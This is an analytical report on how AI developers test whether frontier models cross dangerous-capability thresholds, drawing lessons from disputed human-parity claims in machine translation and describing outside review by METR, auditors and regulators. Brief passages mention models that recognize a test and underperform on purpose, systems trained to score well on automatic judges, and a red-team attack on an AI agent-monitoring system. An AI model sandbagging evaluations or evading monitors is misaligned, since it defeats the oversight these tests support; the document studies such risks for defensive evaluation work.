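If S(t) is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues found that S(t) was still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models they examined on AISI's cybersecurity exercises.

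The right amount of elicitation effort depends on the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that the resources used for elicitation should reflect "those available to actors in threat models". The evaluators liked the rule but wanted the developer to specify those resources. McFadyen and colleagues suggest reporting the whole curve, because the high end shows what a well-funded group could do and the low end shows what everyone else could do.

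Evaluators also need to take care over how many attempts they allow a model. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on their own computer but would struggle to on a live network.

For Anthropic's threshold on known weapons, testing a model after a million-dollar training run to elicit its abilities would overstate what most novices could do with it on the company's servers. The threshold on novel weapons concerns better-resourced teams, so more elicitation is appropriate. If anyone can download the model, the distinction between novices and these teams largely disappears, because a novice can use a version that somebody else has retrained.

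A model that recognizes a test may also underperform on purpose. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

### Thresholds a developer would rather not reach

Anthropic replaced its older policy in February 2026, and Williams and Freund summarize its case for doing so in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI. In their summary, reaching a higher threshold under the older policy would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one.

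In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account warrants some caution because it supports a change he had wanted for about a year. But it is also embarrassing for his own employer's risk assessments, which makes the pressure easier to believe.

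Developers have nevertheless announced several threshold crossings early, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in summer 2025. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* notes that, within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all went from denying that their models had dangerous biological abilities to saying that their strongest models might.

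Most of these cases fit the argument about incentives quite well. Anthropic says it could apply the 2025 protections at a reasonable cost. The pressure Karnofsky describes came from higher thresholds, which would have required security against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Astra is a better counterexample, because OpenAI put much of its work on hold. Even so, the company released the model two days after confirming that it had reached the highest level. None of these announcements kept a model off the market for long, so they provide little evidence of what a developer would do if one did. They also cannot show how many crossings developers missed or chose not to declare.

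Anthropic's new policy reduces the conflict by attaching lighter consequences to reaching a threshold. Karnofsky expects this to make honest reporting easier. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its research threshold, and the change may have helped, although its models had also improved a great deal by then. Williams and Freund worry that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. They still came to view the change more favorably, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. A developer could better preserve both honest reporting and protection against such risks by requiring lighter safeguards at an early threshold and severe ones only at a later threshold. It would then have less reason to hide that it had reached the first.

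### The cost of a false alarm

If a developer fails to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, people can use a dangerous ability without the protections meant for it. But overcorrecting also does harm. When filters block legitimate work, customers ask for exemptions that staff have to review. Delaying a release withholds a useful model from everyone, including people who would have used it for defense.

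Burdensome safety requirements can also harm safety work. Karnofsky argues that they divert the people who care most about safety from more important tasks. Employees who think a safeguard is unreasonable may follow its wording while ignoring its purpose, and may come to resent safety measures in general. Karnofsky is unsure whether even the filters introduced in 2025 were worth the effort. These judgments are based on experience rather than measurement, and they come from inside a company that has to pay for the safeguards. They are plausible, though, and a developer could measure some of these effects, starting with how many harmless requests its filters block.

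Warnings also lose credibility when too many prove wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 9 of them along with 18 of the 90 harmless ones. A third of the 27 warnings are right. If the tester lowers the threshold for a warning to catch the last dangerous model, and the test then flags 45 harmless ones, only 10 of 55 warnings are right, or 18%. Governments and other companies would have good reason to take the next warning less seriously.

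More than nine months after Anthropic activated the 2025 protections, and after a large laboratory trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk from its models was high. Karnofsky therefore fears that a unilateral slowdown would look like crying wolf.

A developer can protect its credibility by saying openly that a safeguard is a precaution, as Anthropic did in 2025, because it can then remove the safeguard later without having been wrong. But Anthropic found that because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

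## How long the corrections stayed true

The researchers who rejected the parity claims were right about the systems they tested, but machine translation kept improving. A finding that AI has not yet reached a threshold goes out of date as soon as somebody builds a better model, and a developer that still relies on it then has the wrong safeguards, even if the test was sound. The WMT contest has continued to compare machines with people, so translation provides a record of how long such findings last.

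### The claims of 2018 and 2019

Microsoft's result was one of two such results in 2018. At that year's WMT contest, a system that translated English news into Czech scored significantly higher than the human reference translation. Läubli and colleagues report that the organizers warned against reading this as parity. Judges had reported badly formed human translations, and the organizers thought the contest's evaluation needed updating "to keep up with the progress in machine translation".

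The evaluation changed in 2019. Judges now saw an article's sentences in their original order, and no source text was itself a translation. Under these rules, judges rated human translation above machine translation for English to Czech. The machines had not become worse, so the new rules most likely explain the result, although new articles and new human translations may have contributed.

The 2019 contest also produced three new claims, all involving a Facebook system. It appeared to beat human translators from English to German, and to match them from English to Russian and from German to English. The judges were still crowd workers and machine-translation researchers, and fewer than half of the crowd workers' judgments came from people who had passed the quality checks.

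Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, repeated the comparisons on about 300 sentences for each direction. Judges saw the neighboring source sentences, could open the whole source article, and ranked the translations side by side. The remaining choices in the table were ties:

| Direction | Judges | Preferred human | Preferred machine |
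|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2 translators | 36.9% | 34.9% |
| English to German | 3 non-translators | 36.7% | 42.3% |
| English to Russian | 4 translators | 42.3% | 34.4% |
| English to Russian | 2 non-translators | 45.5% | 35.8% |

The human lead in Russian was significant for both kinds of judge, so Toral rejected that claim. In German, neither kind of judge had a significant preference, so Toral rejected the claim that the machine was better than people but accepted parity.

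That parity is a finding of no significant difference. Excluding ties, the translators preferred the human version in 222 of 432 choices, or 51.4%, with a 90% interval from 47.4% to 55.3%. If Toral had decided beforehand to count anything between 45% and 55% as equal, the result would have narrowly failed that test of equality, because the interval extends past 55%.

For German to English, the result depended on which human translation the machine's was compared with. The contest's judges had compared the machine's output and one human translation with a second human translation, the reference. The machine's wording was much closer to the reference (a BLEU score of 35.9, against 21.9 for the first human translation), so judges may have marked the first human translation down for phrasing things differently. When Toral's two translators compared the texts directly, they preferred the first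 human translation to the machine's in 325 of 544 choices, but had no significant preference between the machine's and the reference.

### When machines moved ahead

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the later WMT rankings in which annotators marked the errors in human and machine translations alike. The human translation ranked first in five of six language directions in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Together with the 2025 results, these rankings give a rough date for when each claim came true:

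| Direction | First claim | Later ranking with people first | Later ranking with machines ahead | Years after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 (human 12th of 16) | 5 |
| English to German | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 (humans 6th and 9th of 19) | 5 |
| English to Russian | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (human 9th to 11th of 19) | 6 |
| English to Czech | 2018 | 2019 | 2025 (human 3rd or 4th of 20) | 7 |

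The premature claims were therefore about five to seven years early. The gaps could be shorter, because machines may have moved ahead in a year these rankings do not cover. Even the one claim Toral accepted held up poorly, since a human translation from English to German still ranked first in 2022 and 2023.

The organizers were cautious about the results. In 2024, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, included "MT is Not Solved Yet" in their subtitle. A year later, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in 10 of 15 directions. For most directions, annotators marked errors with the whole document in view and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. Some of the average scores were:

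| Direction | Human | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

A claim that machines have reached parity "in translation" would overstate their performance by ten points for Icelandic and understate it by almost thirteen for Russian. The parity for Maasai means little, because the judges considered both the human and machine translations nearly worthless.

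The contest's choice of texts makes the machines' wins more convincing. For news, speech and social media, a program picked documents it predicted machines would translate badly. The organizers then had people judge the half of the full test on which the machines' translations differed most. If these steps changed the ranking, they should have favored the human translators. For the Czech speech recordings, the human translators also worked from corrected transcripts, while the machines received automatic ones with errors. Gemini still beat the human translations from Czech into German and Ukrainian.

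The human side of the comparison is less convincing. Each translation came from an agency, without the extra checking that a sworn or published translation gets. Tom Kocmi, who led both sets of findings, described translators as working under fatigue and time pressure, according to the trade publication Slator. Slator also reports that he considers claims of human parity unreliable. In Russian, the machines may have beaten a poor translation, since two language models gave the human version the lowest average score of the 13 human translations they assessed. For English to Czech, the findings list only one annotator, so nobody can check whether another judge would have agreed.

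One result did hold up when it was rechecked. A researcher with translation experience re-annotated 40 documents translated from English into Serbian, because the official judges had missed obviously wrong words and marked some correct passages as errors. The researcher concluded that the official scores may have underrated the human translation, but that Gemini's was still clearly better.

The 2025 results support the claim that the best machines match or beat ordinary agency translation in most of the language directions tested. They do not show that machines match the best work a translator can do. The same issue was unresolved in speech recognition, where Microsoft used a transcription vendor as its human baseline and IBM used hand-picked transcribers.

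### People back on top in 2026

In the 2026 contest, people again had the highest average. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the scores from the published judgments and found that human translation from scratch ranked first of 44 entries. But human entries appeared in only six of the 16 translation directions studied. In 2025, judges had scored human translations in four of those six, and people had led in three. Other entries covered a different mix of languages, so the averages are a poor guide to who would win in any one direction.

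The contest also included machine translations that people had corrected. Whether any machine beat these depended on how Kanojia and colleagues averaged the scores:

- When every passage counted equally, the corrected translations ranked eighth, behind six of the competing systems.
- When every document counted equally, they ranked second, behind only the human translation from scratch.

Software documents had up to 37 passages each, while each spoken recording had only one. Counting documents equally therefore gave much more weight to speech, where the human entries did comparatively well. Safety testers must also choose whether to average over questions, subjects or whole projects, and they should do so before seeing the scores.

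These comparisons are becoming harder to repeat because the human baseline is disappearing. WMT (2026) told participants that any reference translations would be machine output that people had corrected or a program had selected. In ten of the 16 translation directions, no people were involved in producing the references. This saves money, but without human translations an evaluator cannot tell whether machines have overtaken people in those languages. AI developers face a similar problem when estimating how fast their researchers would work without AI.

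Better judges could still overturn some of the recent results. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while the annotators had found only 21% of the errors that the translators marked. The extra errors might be spread evenly between human and machine translations, which would leave the rankings unchanged, but in 2018 the errors that weaker judges missed were mostly the machine's.

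### Machines as judges

If programs could judge translations as well as people do, evaluators could repeat these comparisons as often as they liked. Tencent tested its judging program, TransRubric, against ten annotators who had studied English. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that the program agreed with a panel of experts about which of two translations was better 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators did. But the annotators averaged 54.7%, and choosing at random would produce agreement about half the time. This parity claim therefore rests on a weak baseline, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores, which may have favored the annotators.

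The program was also much more consistent. Its repeated scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with almost 16 across the ten people. Consistency helps an evaluator detect a small change between two versions of a model, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

In 2026, another automatic judge did make a large mistake about human work. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that the judge gave corrected machine output an average rank of 1.3 and human translation from scratch 13.3. Its developers suggested that it might be rewarding polish or penalizing translators for departing from the source's structure. The second explanation is more likely, because the human judges ranked translation from scratch first overall.

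Developers can also train a system to score well with automatic scoring programs. In 2025 the translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for almost every direction. Its developers had used similar programs in training, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that this explains why people ranked it lower. It came first in the automatic ranking from English to Egyptian Arabic, but people gave it 3.2 points out of 100. Many systems had written standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mistake that such programs tend not to penalize. A safety threshold based on an automatic score could have the same problem, especially if developers trained on that score.

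### No firm date for telephone speech

Speech recognition has no comparable record. In the 2017 measurements, IBM's system was 3.5 percentage points behind its best transcriber on CallHome, and those measurements cannot show whether or when machines closed that gap. A lower machine error rate on the same recordings would not settle the question either, because researchers have been tuning their systems on that test since 2000.

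Recent translation contests offer some indirect evidence. Speech was the hardest material to translate in 2025, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. In 2026, human translations of spoken recordings averaged 83.4, while a set of automatically selected machine translations of the same recordings averaged 69.2. But many of those machine translations came from weaker open models, and the scores combine errors in recognizing speech with errors in translating it. The number of years between the 2016 claim and a well-supported one is therefore unknown for conversational, noisy or accented speech.

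To find out, somebody would have to give new recordings to a current system and to transcribers who work as carefully as IBM's did. The recordings should include overlapping speakers and a range of accents, and the results should be reported separately for each group.

### How long "not yet" lasts

The premature claims of parity took years to come true, but a correct finding that machines had not yet reached parity could become outdated much faster. A human translation from English to German ranked first in the 2023 contest, but the two human translations in the 2024 contest ranked sixth and ninth, so a finding based on the 2023 result would have stayed correct for about a year.

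In cybersecurity, one finding held for only one model generation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the simulated network Zero Energy, but the company's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every completed run. If a developer had cited Sol's failures to argue for lighter safeguards, the argument would have been correct for Sol but badly wrong once Astra replaced it. A rule-out finding should therefore specify the model it covers and should not be applied to the next one without new tests.

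Failures on whole tasks give especially little warning. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model fails each one 10% of the time, independently of the others. If developers halve that failure rate three times, the chance of completing the attack changes as follows:

| Failure rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2.5% | 44% |
| 1.25% | 67% |

A tester who measured only complete attacks would see a 3% success rate at the start and might think the danger was remote. Measuring each step as well would show that the model already succeeded at nine out of ten steps, and repeating that measurement later would show how quickly the failure rate was falling.

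### Setting a warning level

A developer needs time to build filters, tighten security or arrange a large trial with people. It can get that time by setting an early-warning level, a lower level of ability that starts these preparations before a model reaches the threshold itself. If ability grows at a steady rate, the right level is

w = θ × 2^(−(T + R) / D)

Here θ is the threshold, T is the time the safeguards take to build, R is the longest gap between tests, and D is the time the measured ability takes to double. R is needed because a model could pass the warning level the day after a test.

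Suppose the threshold is a 40-hour time horizon, safeguards take six months to build, and the developer tests every three months. The AI Security Institute estimated that time horizons in cybersecurity were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate the warning level should be about 10.6 hours. If time horizons doubled every seven months, as METR found for software tasks, it could be about 16.4 hours. A lower warning level is also easier to measure. METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the developer might be able to measure the warning level but not the threshold.

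The formula fails if models improve in large jumps. A model four times as capable as the developer's last one could pass both the warning level and the threshold in a single release. The developer should therefore make the gap between the two at least as large as the biggest jump between its past models. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer had a similar purpose, but it was based on the scale of training. Measured ability at the task should be a better guide to how close a model is to the threshold.

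Disputed parity claims may also serve as early warnings. Microsoft's comparison was too easy to establish parity, but a machine that passes an easy comparison is often closer to passing a hard one. For the four directions with a known date, the claim came several years before a better-supported result. A developer could use deliberately easy comparisons as early warnings, by testing single steps, asking written questions or using ordinary professionals as the baseline, and keep the strict comparison for the threshold itself.

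It could not count on having years to respond. In cybersecurity, a model mastered the AI Security Institute's longest self-contained exercises in spring 2026, and others were reliably solving Zero Energy by the autumn, so the warning from the exercises came perhaps half a year ahead. (Hacking and translation are too different for these two periods to show how much progress has sped up.)

Easy comparisons will also produce false alarms. Models matched experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices. Passing a warning level should therefore lead to inexpensive or reversible steps, such as preparing filters and recruiting participants for a trial, rather than a halt in development.

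### When to test again

Calendar intervals are simple, but the right interval depends on how close the last result was. If a model's measured ability is c, the time left before its successors reach the threshold is roughly

time left = D × log₂(θ / c)

With the same 40-hour threshold and a doubling time of 4.7 months, a developer whose model has a 12-hour time horizon has about eight months before a model reaches the threshold. Building the safeguards takes six of those months, so the developer should test again within two months or start building now. If the model's time horizon were two hours, the developer would have about 14 months before it had to start building. It should still test every major new model, because the doubling time is an average and the next release may not follow it.

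A model can need retesting even when it hasn't changed. A larger token budget alone sharply raised the AI Security Institute's estimates for the strongest models. A developer should therefore retest an older model when it becomes much cheaper to run or when somebody releases much better tools for it.

Each new round also needs a test that the models have not already mastered. WMT responded to saturation in 2025 by choosing harder texts, so a score of 85 that year may represent better work than a 90 the year before. Safety testers can keep some secret tasks from the previous version and give both the retained and new tasks to the old and new models. If the old model scores 80% on the retained tasks and 50% on the new ones, the new tasks are harder, and a score of 60% on them from the next model is progress, even though it looks like a decline. Whenever the threshold refers to human performance,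 people should attempt the new tasks too, because tasks chosen to be hard for machines may be harder or easier for people than the old ones.

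## Letting outsiders check a threshold finding

Retesting keeps a finding current, but a developer that repeats its own test may also repeat its own mistakes. Within six months of Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation, two outside teams, Läubli's and Toral's, had published re-evaluations that found mistakes in its study.

### What let critics correct the parity claim

Hassan and colleagues had defined parity precisely, as no statistically significant difference between two sets of scores, so critics could check the claim and also object to the definition. The test sentences came from a public contest, and Toral's team could separate those first written in English from the rest. Microsoft released its translations, so Läubli's team could show the same texts to professional translators as whole articles. Microsoft also released the ratings, which Toral's team used to recalculate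 the result for original Chinese alone. Nobody could have learned from the average scores that the more than 1,800 ratings per entry covered only 181 different sentences.

Hassan and colleagues had planned for outside checks. They collected three ratings of every translation, more than their method required, partly to allow "more thorough external validation". They also kept the developers of the translation systems from seeing the human translations that the systems' output would be compared with. These precautions were sensible, but they could not reveal that half the Chinese text had been translated from English, or that judges missed errors when they read sentences one at a time.

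Outsiders can check whether researchers followed their stated procedure, reanalyze the study's data, or rerun its tests to collect new results, perhaps with different judges or material. Microsoft's study would probably have passed a check of procedure. Its critics had to reanalyze the ratings and rerun the judging to find the problems.

Only a rerun can expose a system that behaves differently during a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, cites Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. The cars did emit less in the laboratory, so recalculating the laboratory figures could not have revealed the fraud. A model that recognizes a test and underperforms on purpose would create the same problem.

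### What outsiders cannot see

AI developers have good reasons not to publish as much as Microsoft did. Detailed questions about modifying a virus could help an attacker, and could end up in the training data of future models. The tested model may be unreleased, or may be a version without safeguards that the company cannot safely share. Information about how the company trained it could also help competitors.

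Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a reader can miss as a result. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

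METR also made its own estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Since the interval includes 2, the estimate neither establishes nor rules out the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

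The result also depends on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but called this guess substantially uncertain.

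Outside researchers could debate these questions much more productively if they had the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

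### What developers report under STREAM

*STREAM* is meant to make test reports easier to check without publishing the dangerous parts. It lists 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for the complete version.

For a threshold finding, the standard's most useful criterion is that the developer should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before the test. In the standard's invented example, a score below 60% rules out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting, because science undergraduates score 60% and the multiple-choice test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more is minor evidence of danger and leads to further testing.

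A related criterion is that the developer states what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion, and whether it registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Under this rule, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it would also have said which results would rule it out.

For tests with hazardous questions, the developer publishes at least one example with the dangerous details removed and says whether its difficulty is typical. If other details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can give them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The public then knows that someone outside the company has seen them.

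Several criteria address problems that affected the parity claims:

- **Test material:** The developer reports how many questions it used and how it chose them if it left some out. Meta, for example, ran only the virology questions that need no images.
- **Judges:** Reports on human graders cover their qualifications, how often they agreed and whether they knew which answers came from the model. If a model did the grading, the developer says whether it compared the grades with those of experts. In one invented example, three experts regrade a random 192 of 1,920 answers.
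- **Human baseline:** The developer describes the people, their time, tools and pay, and any difference between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline explains why and offers another comparison. Comparing each model only with earlier ones is risky, because the standard of what seems acceptable can rise with every release.
- **Elicitation:** The developer names the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the tools it could use and the limits on its time or tokens.

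The developer also reports the average score with its uncertainty, and the results under any other test conditions it tried. A hypothetical model might score 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with extra software, and 63.7% with a larger budget and the best of five answers. Under the 60% threshold from the earlier example, only the third result would count as crossing the line.

Two further criteria concern the decision itself. Developers report how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. The criterion on disagreement would cover the worrying answers that five Anthropic employees initially gave about Opus 4.6.

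A report can meet every *STREAM* criterion and still describe a bad test, because the criteria cover only the quality of reporting. This version is meant for sets of test questions, and *STREAM* warns that it isn't sufficient for trials with novices. *STREAM* also gives readers less than Microsoft did, with one example question instead of the whole test and summary statistics instead of individual ratings, so they can criticize the method but usually can't reanalyze the data. A report loses only one point for omitting the rule-out scores, the same as for omitting the example question.

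### Who can check what in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the main arrangements for outside checks allowed the following:

| Arrangement | Check procedure | Reanalyze data | Rerun tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external review | In part | Only figures in the private report | Not guaranteed |
| Anthropic's annual compliance review | Yes | No | No |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Yes | Yes | In part |
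| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Within an agreed scope | Within an agreed scope | Within an agreed scope |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the law applies |

Anthropic requires an external review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that the company has concluded is over the AI research threshold and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging the risk for themselves. A finding that a model is below the threshold does not trigger a review, even though that finding lets a developer continue with lighter safeguards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can request a review in other cases.

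The reviewer receives the report with only legally required redactions. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. Anthropic expects to answer follow-up questions, but its policy does not commit it to giving reviewers the underlying data or access to the model.

METR has also reviewed reports when the policy did not require it to. For the February 2026 report, METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers can see how METR's opinion changed. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws partly on METR's own time-horizon tests and impressions from public use. METR could gather this evidence because Opus 4.6 was already public. For an unreleased model, it would have needed Anthropic's help.

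The annual compliance review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could discover that Anthropic had published a report late, or had shared the unredacted version with fewer than the promised 200 employees, but would not look for leading questions in a staff survey.

To check procedure, outsiders also need commitments specific enough that a company could clearly break them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria, and the highest score, Anthropic's, was only 34%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and an auditor can hardly show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way.

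METR's staff inside Anthropic can look much deeper. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six of them have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto their publications, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). METR's November estimate shows that outsiders can now reanalyze a lot of internal data. They have less freedom to rerun tests, since METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models for that work. In a separate exercise listed among METR's projects, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

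SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

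The criticism about authority is correct, and it will matter most if METR ever reaches a conclusion that would seriously hurt Anthropic. The criticism about independence is weaker. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also published a finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold the company said they had not. Anthropic's policy for external reviews excludes people with a financial interest in the company or with family, romantic or household ties to its staff, but it does not exclude friends.

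OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI says that for GPT-5, these teams used their own methods to study risks such as deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within an agreed scope, so outsiders need to know whether that scope includes the evidence for a threshold finding.

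The AI Security Institute's work on Astra shows what a rerun can add. The institute used its own simulated network, so its support for the Critical rating did not depend on OpenAI's choice of test.

The White House accord of September 2026 could extend outside checks to more companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), but minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later. The auditors may have to start work before they know what standard to apply. The focus on internal controls suggests the auditors will mainly check procedure.

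The European Commission has the strongest powers, at least on paper. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike METR, it does not need a developer's continued goodwill. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers companies' internal testing. If they are right, the Commission might be unable to check a model until a company prepares to release it, even though a model that speeds up AI research can be dangerous well before then.

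### A worked specification

A developer can make a threshold finding easier to check by deciding in advance how it will reach it. The following invented test is for the part of Anthropic's AI research threshold that concerns replacing the research staff:

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | 60 new research and engineering projects lasting one to four weeks, which an outside evaluator picks at random from all those the company is about to start |
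| Comparison group | The employees who would normally do each project, with their usual AI tools |
| Judges | Three experts per project, who do not know which result is the model's |
| Elicitation budget | Up to five times the cost of the employees' work |
| Decision rule | The company rules the threshold out only if the upper one-sided 95% bound on the model's success rate is below 40% |
| Retest date | Before wide internal use of the next major model, and within six months in any case |
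| Evidence to release | The rule before the test; afterwards, the cost and all three judgments for every project |

The model starts from the same brief as the employees and works without human help. It succeeds if two or more judges rate its result at least as good as the employees'. A model equal to the staff should succeed on at least half the projects, so the 40% limit leaves a margin of 10 percentage points. The budget matches the threshold's cost limit.

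If p is the share of the n projects on which the model succeeds, one standard formula for the upper bound is

U = [p + z²/2n + z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. With 60 projects, it gives these results:

| Successes | Success rate | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25% | about 35% | Ruled out |
| 17 | 28% | about 39% | Ruled out |
| 18 | 30% | just over 40% | Not ruled out |
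| 21 | 35% | about 46% | Not ruled out |

With 21 successes, the model's measured success rate is below 40%, but the test is too small to rule out a true rate above 40%. If the true rate were exactly 40%, the company would wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold about 4% of the time. If the true rate were 25%, the company would correctly reach that conclusion about 77% of the time.

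A model might do well on 60 separate projects and still be bad at deciding which projects the company should pursue over several years, so "not ruled out" does not mean that the model can replace the staff. The company would need further evidence to establish that, and it would apply the safeguards while gathering that evidence.

The other part of the threshold, a doubling in the rate of AI progress, needs its own rule. The company could require the upper bound of the estimated acceleration to be below 2. METR's estimate of 1.9 would not meet this rule, because its interval extends to 2.8.

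The company would not need to release much evidence. A 60-row table could show each project's general type, its costs and the three judgments without revealing any research methods. Outsiders could still use it to check whether one lenient judge changed the verdict, or whether the model failed at only one kind of work. The evaluator would see the full results, rerun some projects and say whether any redaction affected the conclusion. Outsiders could check the procedure by comparing the published rule with what the company did.

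### Cost, rigidity and training for the test

The test would be expensive. If the employees' work costs an average of $50,000 per project, the model's budget is up to $250,000 per project, or $15 million in total. The judges also have to read 120 results. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research staff, $15 million is 1.5% of that budget, which seems reasonable for a decision this important. A smaller developer might not be able to afford it.

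A company can avoid some of the cost. The employees' work adds nothing to it, because they would have done these projects anyway. The company can clear a much weaker model with cheaper tests if the model fails at something every project requires. If it runs the projects in batches, it can also stop after the eighteenth success, because the remaining projects can't change the verdict. A model with a true success rate of 50% would reach that point after about 36 projects.

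Esposito and Zhang give a reason not to leave the funding entirely to developers. A private test producer gets only part of the benefit that a valid test brings to society, so it tends to invest too little. Governments or a group of developers could pay for the outside evaluator and judges, which would also make the evaluator less dependent on any one company.

The objection that the test is rigid is partly right. The company clears a model with 17 successes in 60 projects but not one with 18, although the evidence is almost the same. Any fixed rule will produce such cases, and publishing the bound at least shows how close the result was. A larger test would help more. A model with a true success rate of 30% has only about a 45% chance of passing with 60 projects, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 140 projects.

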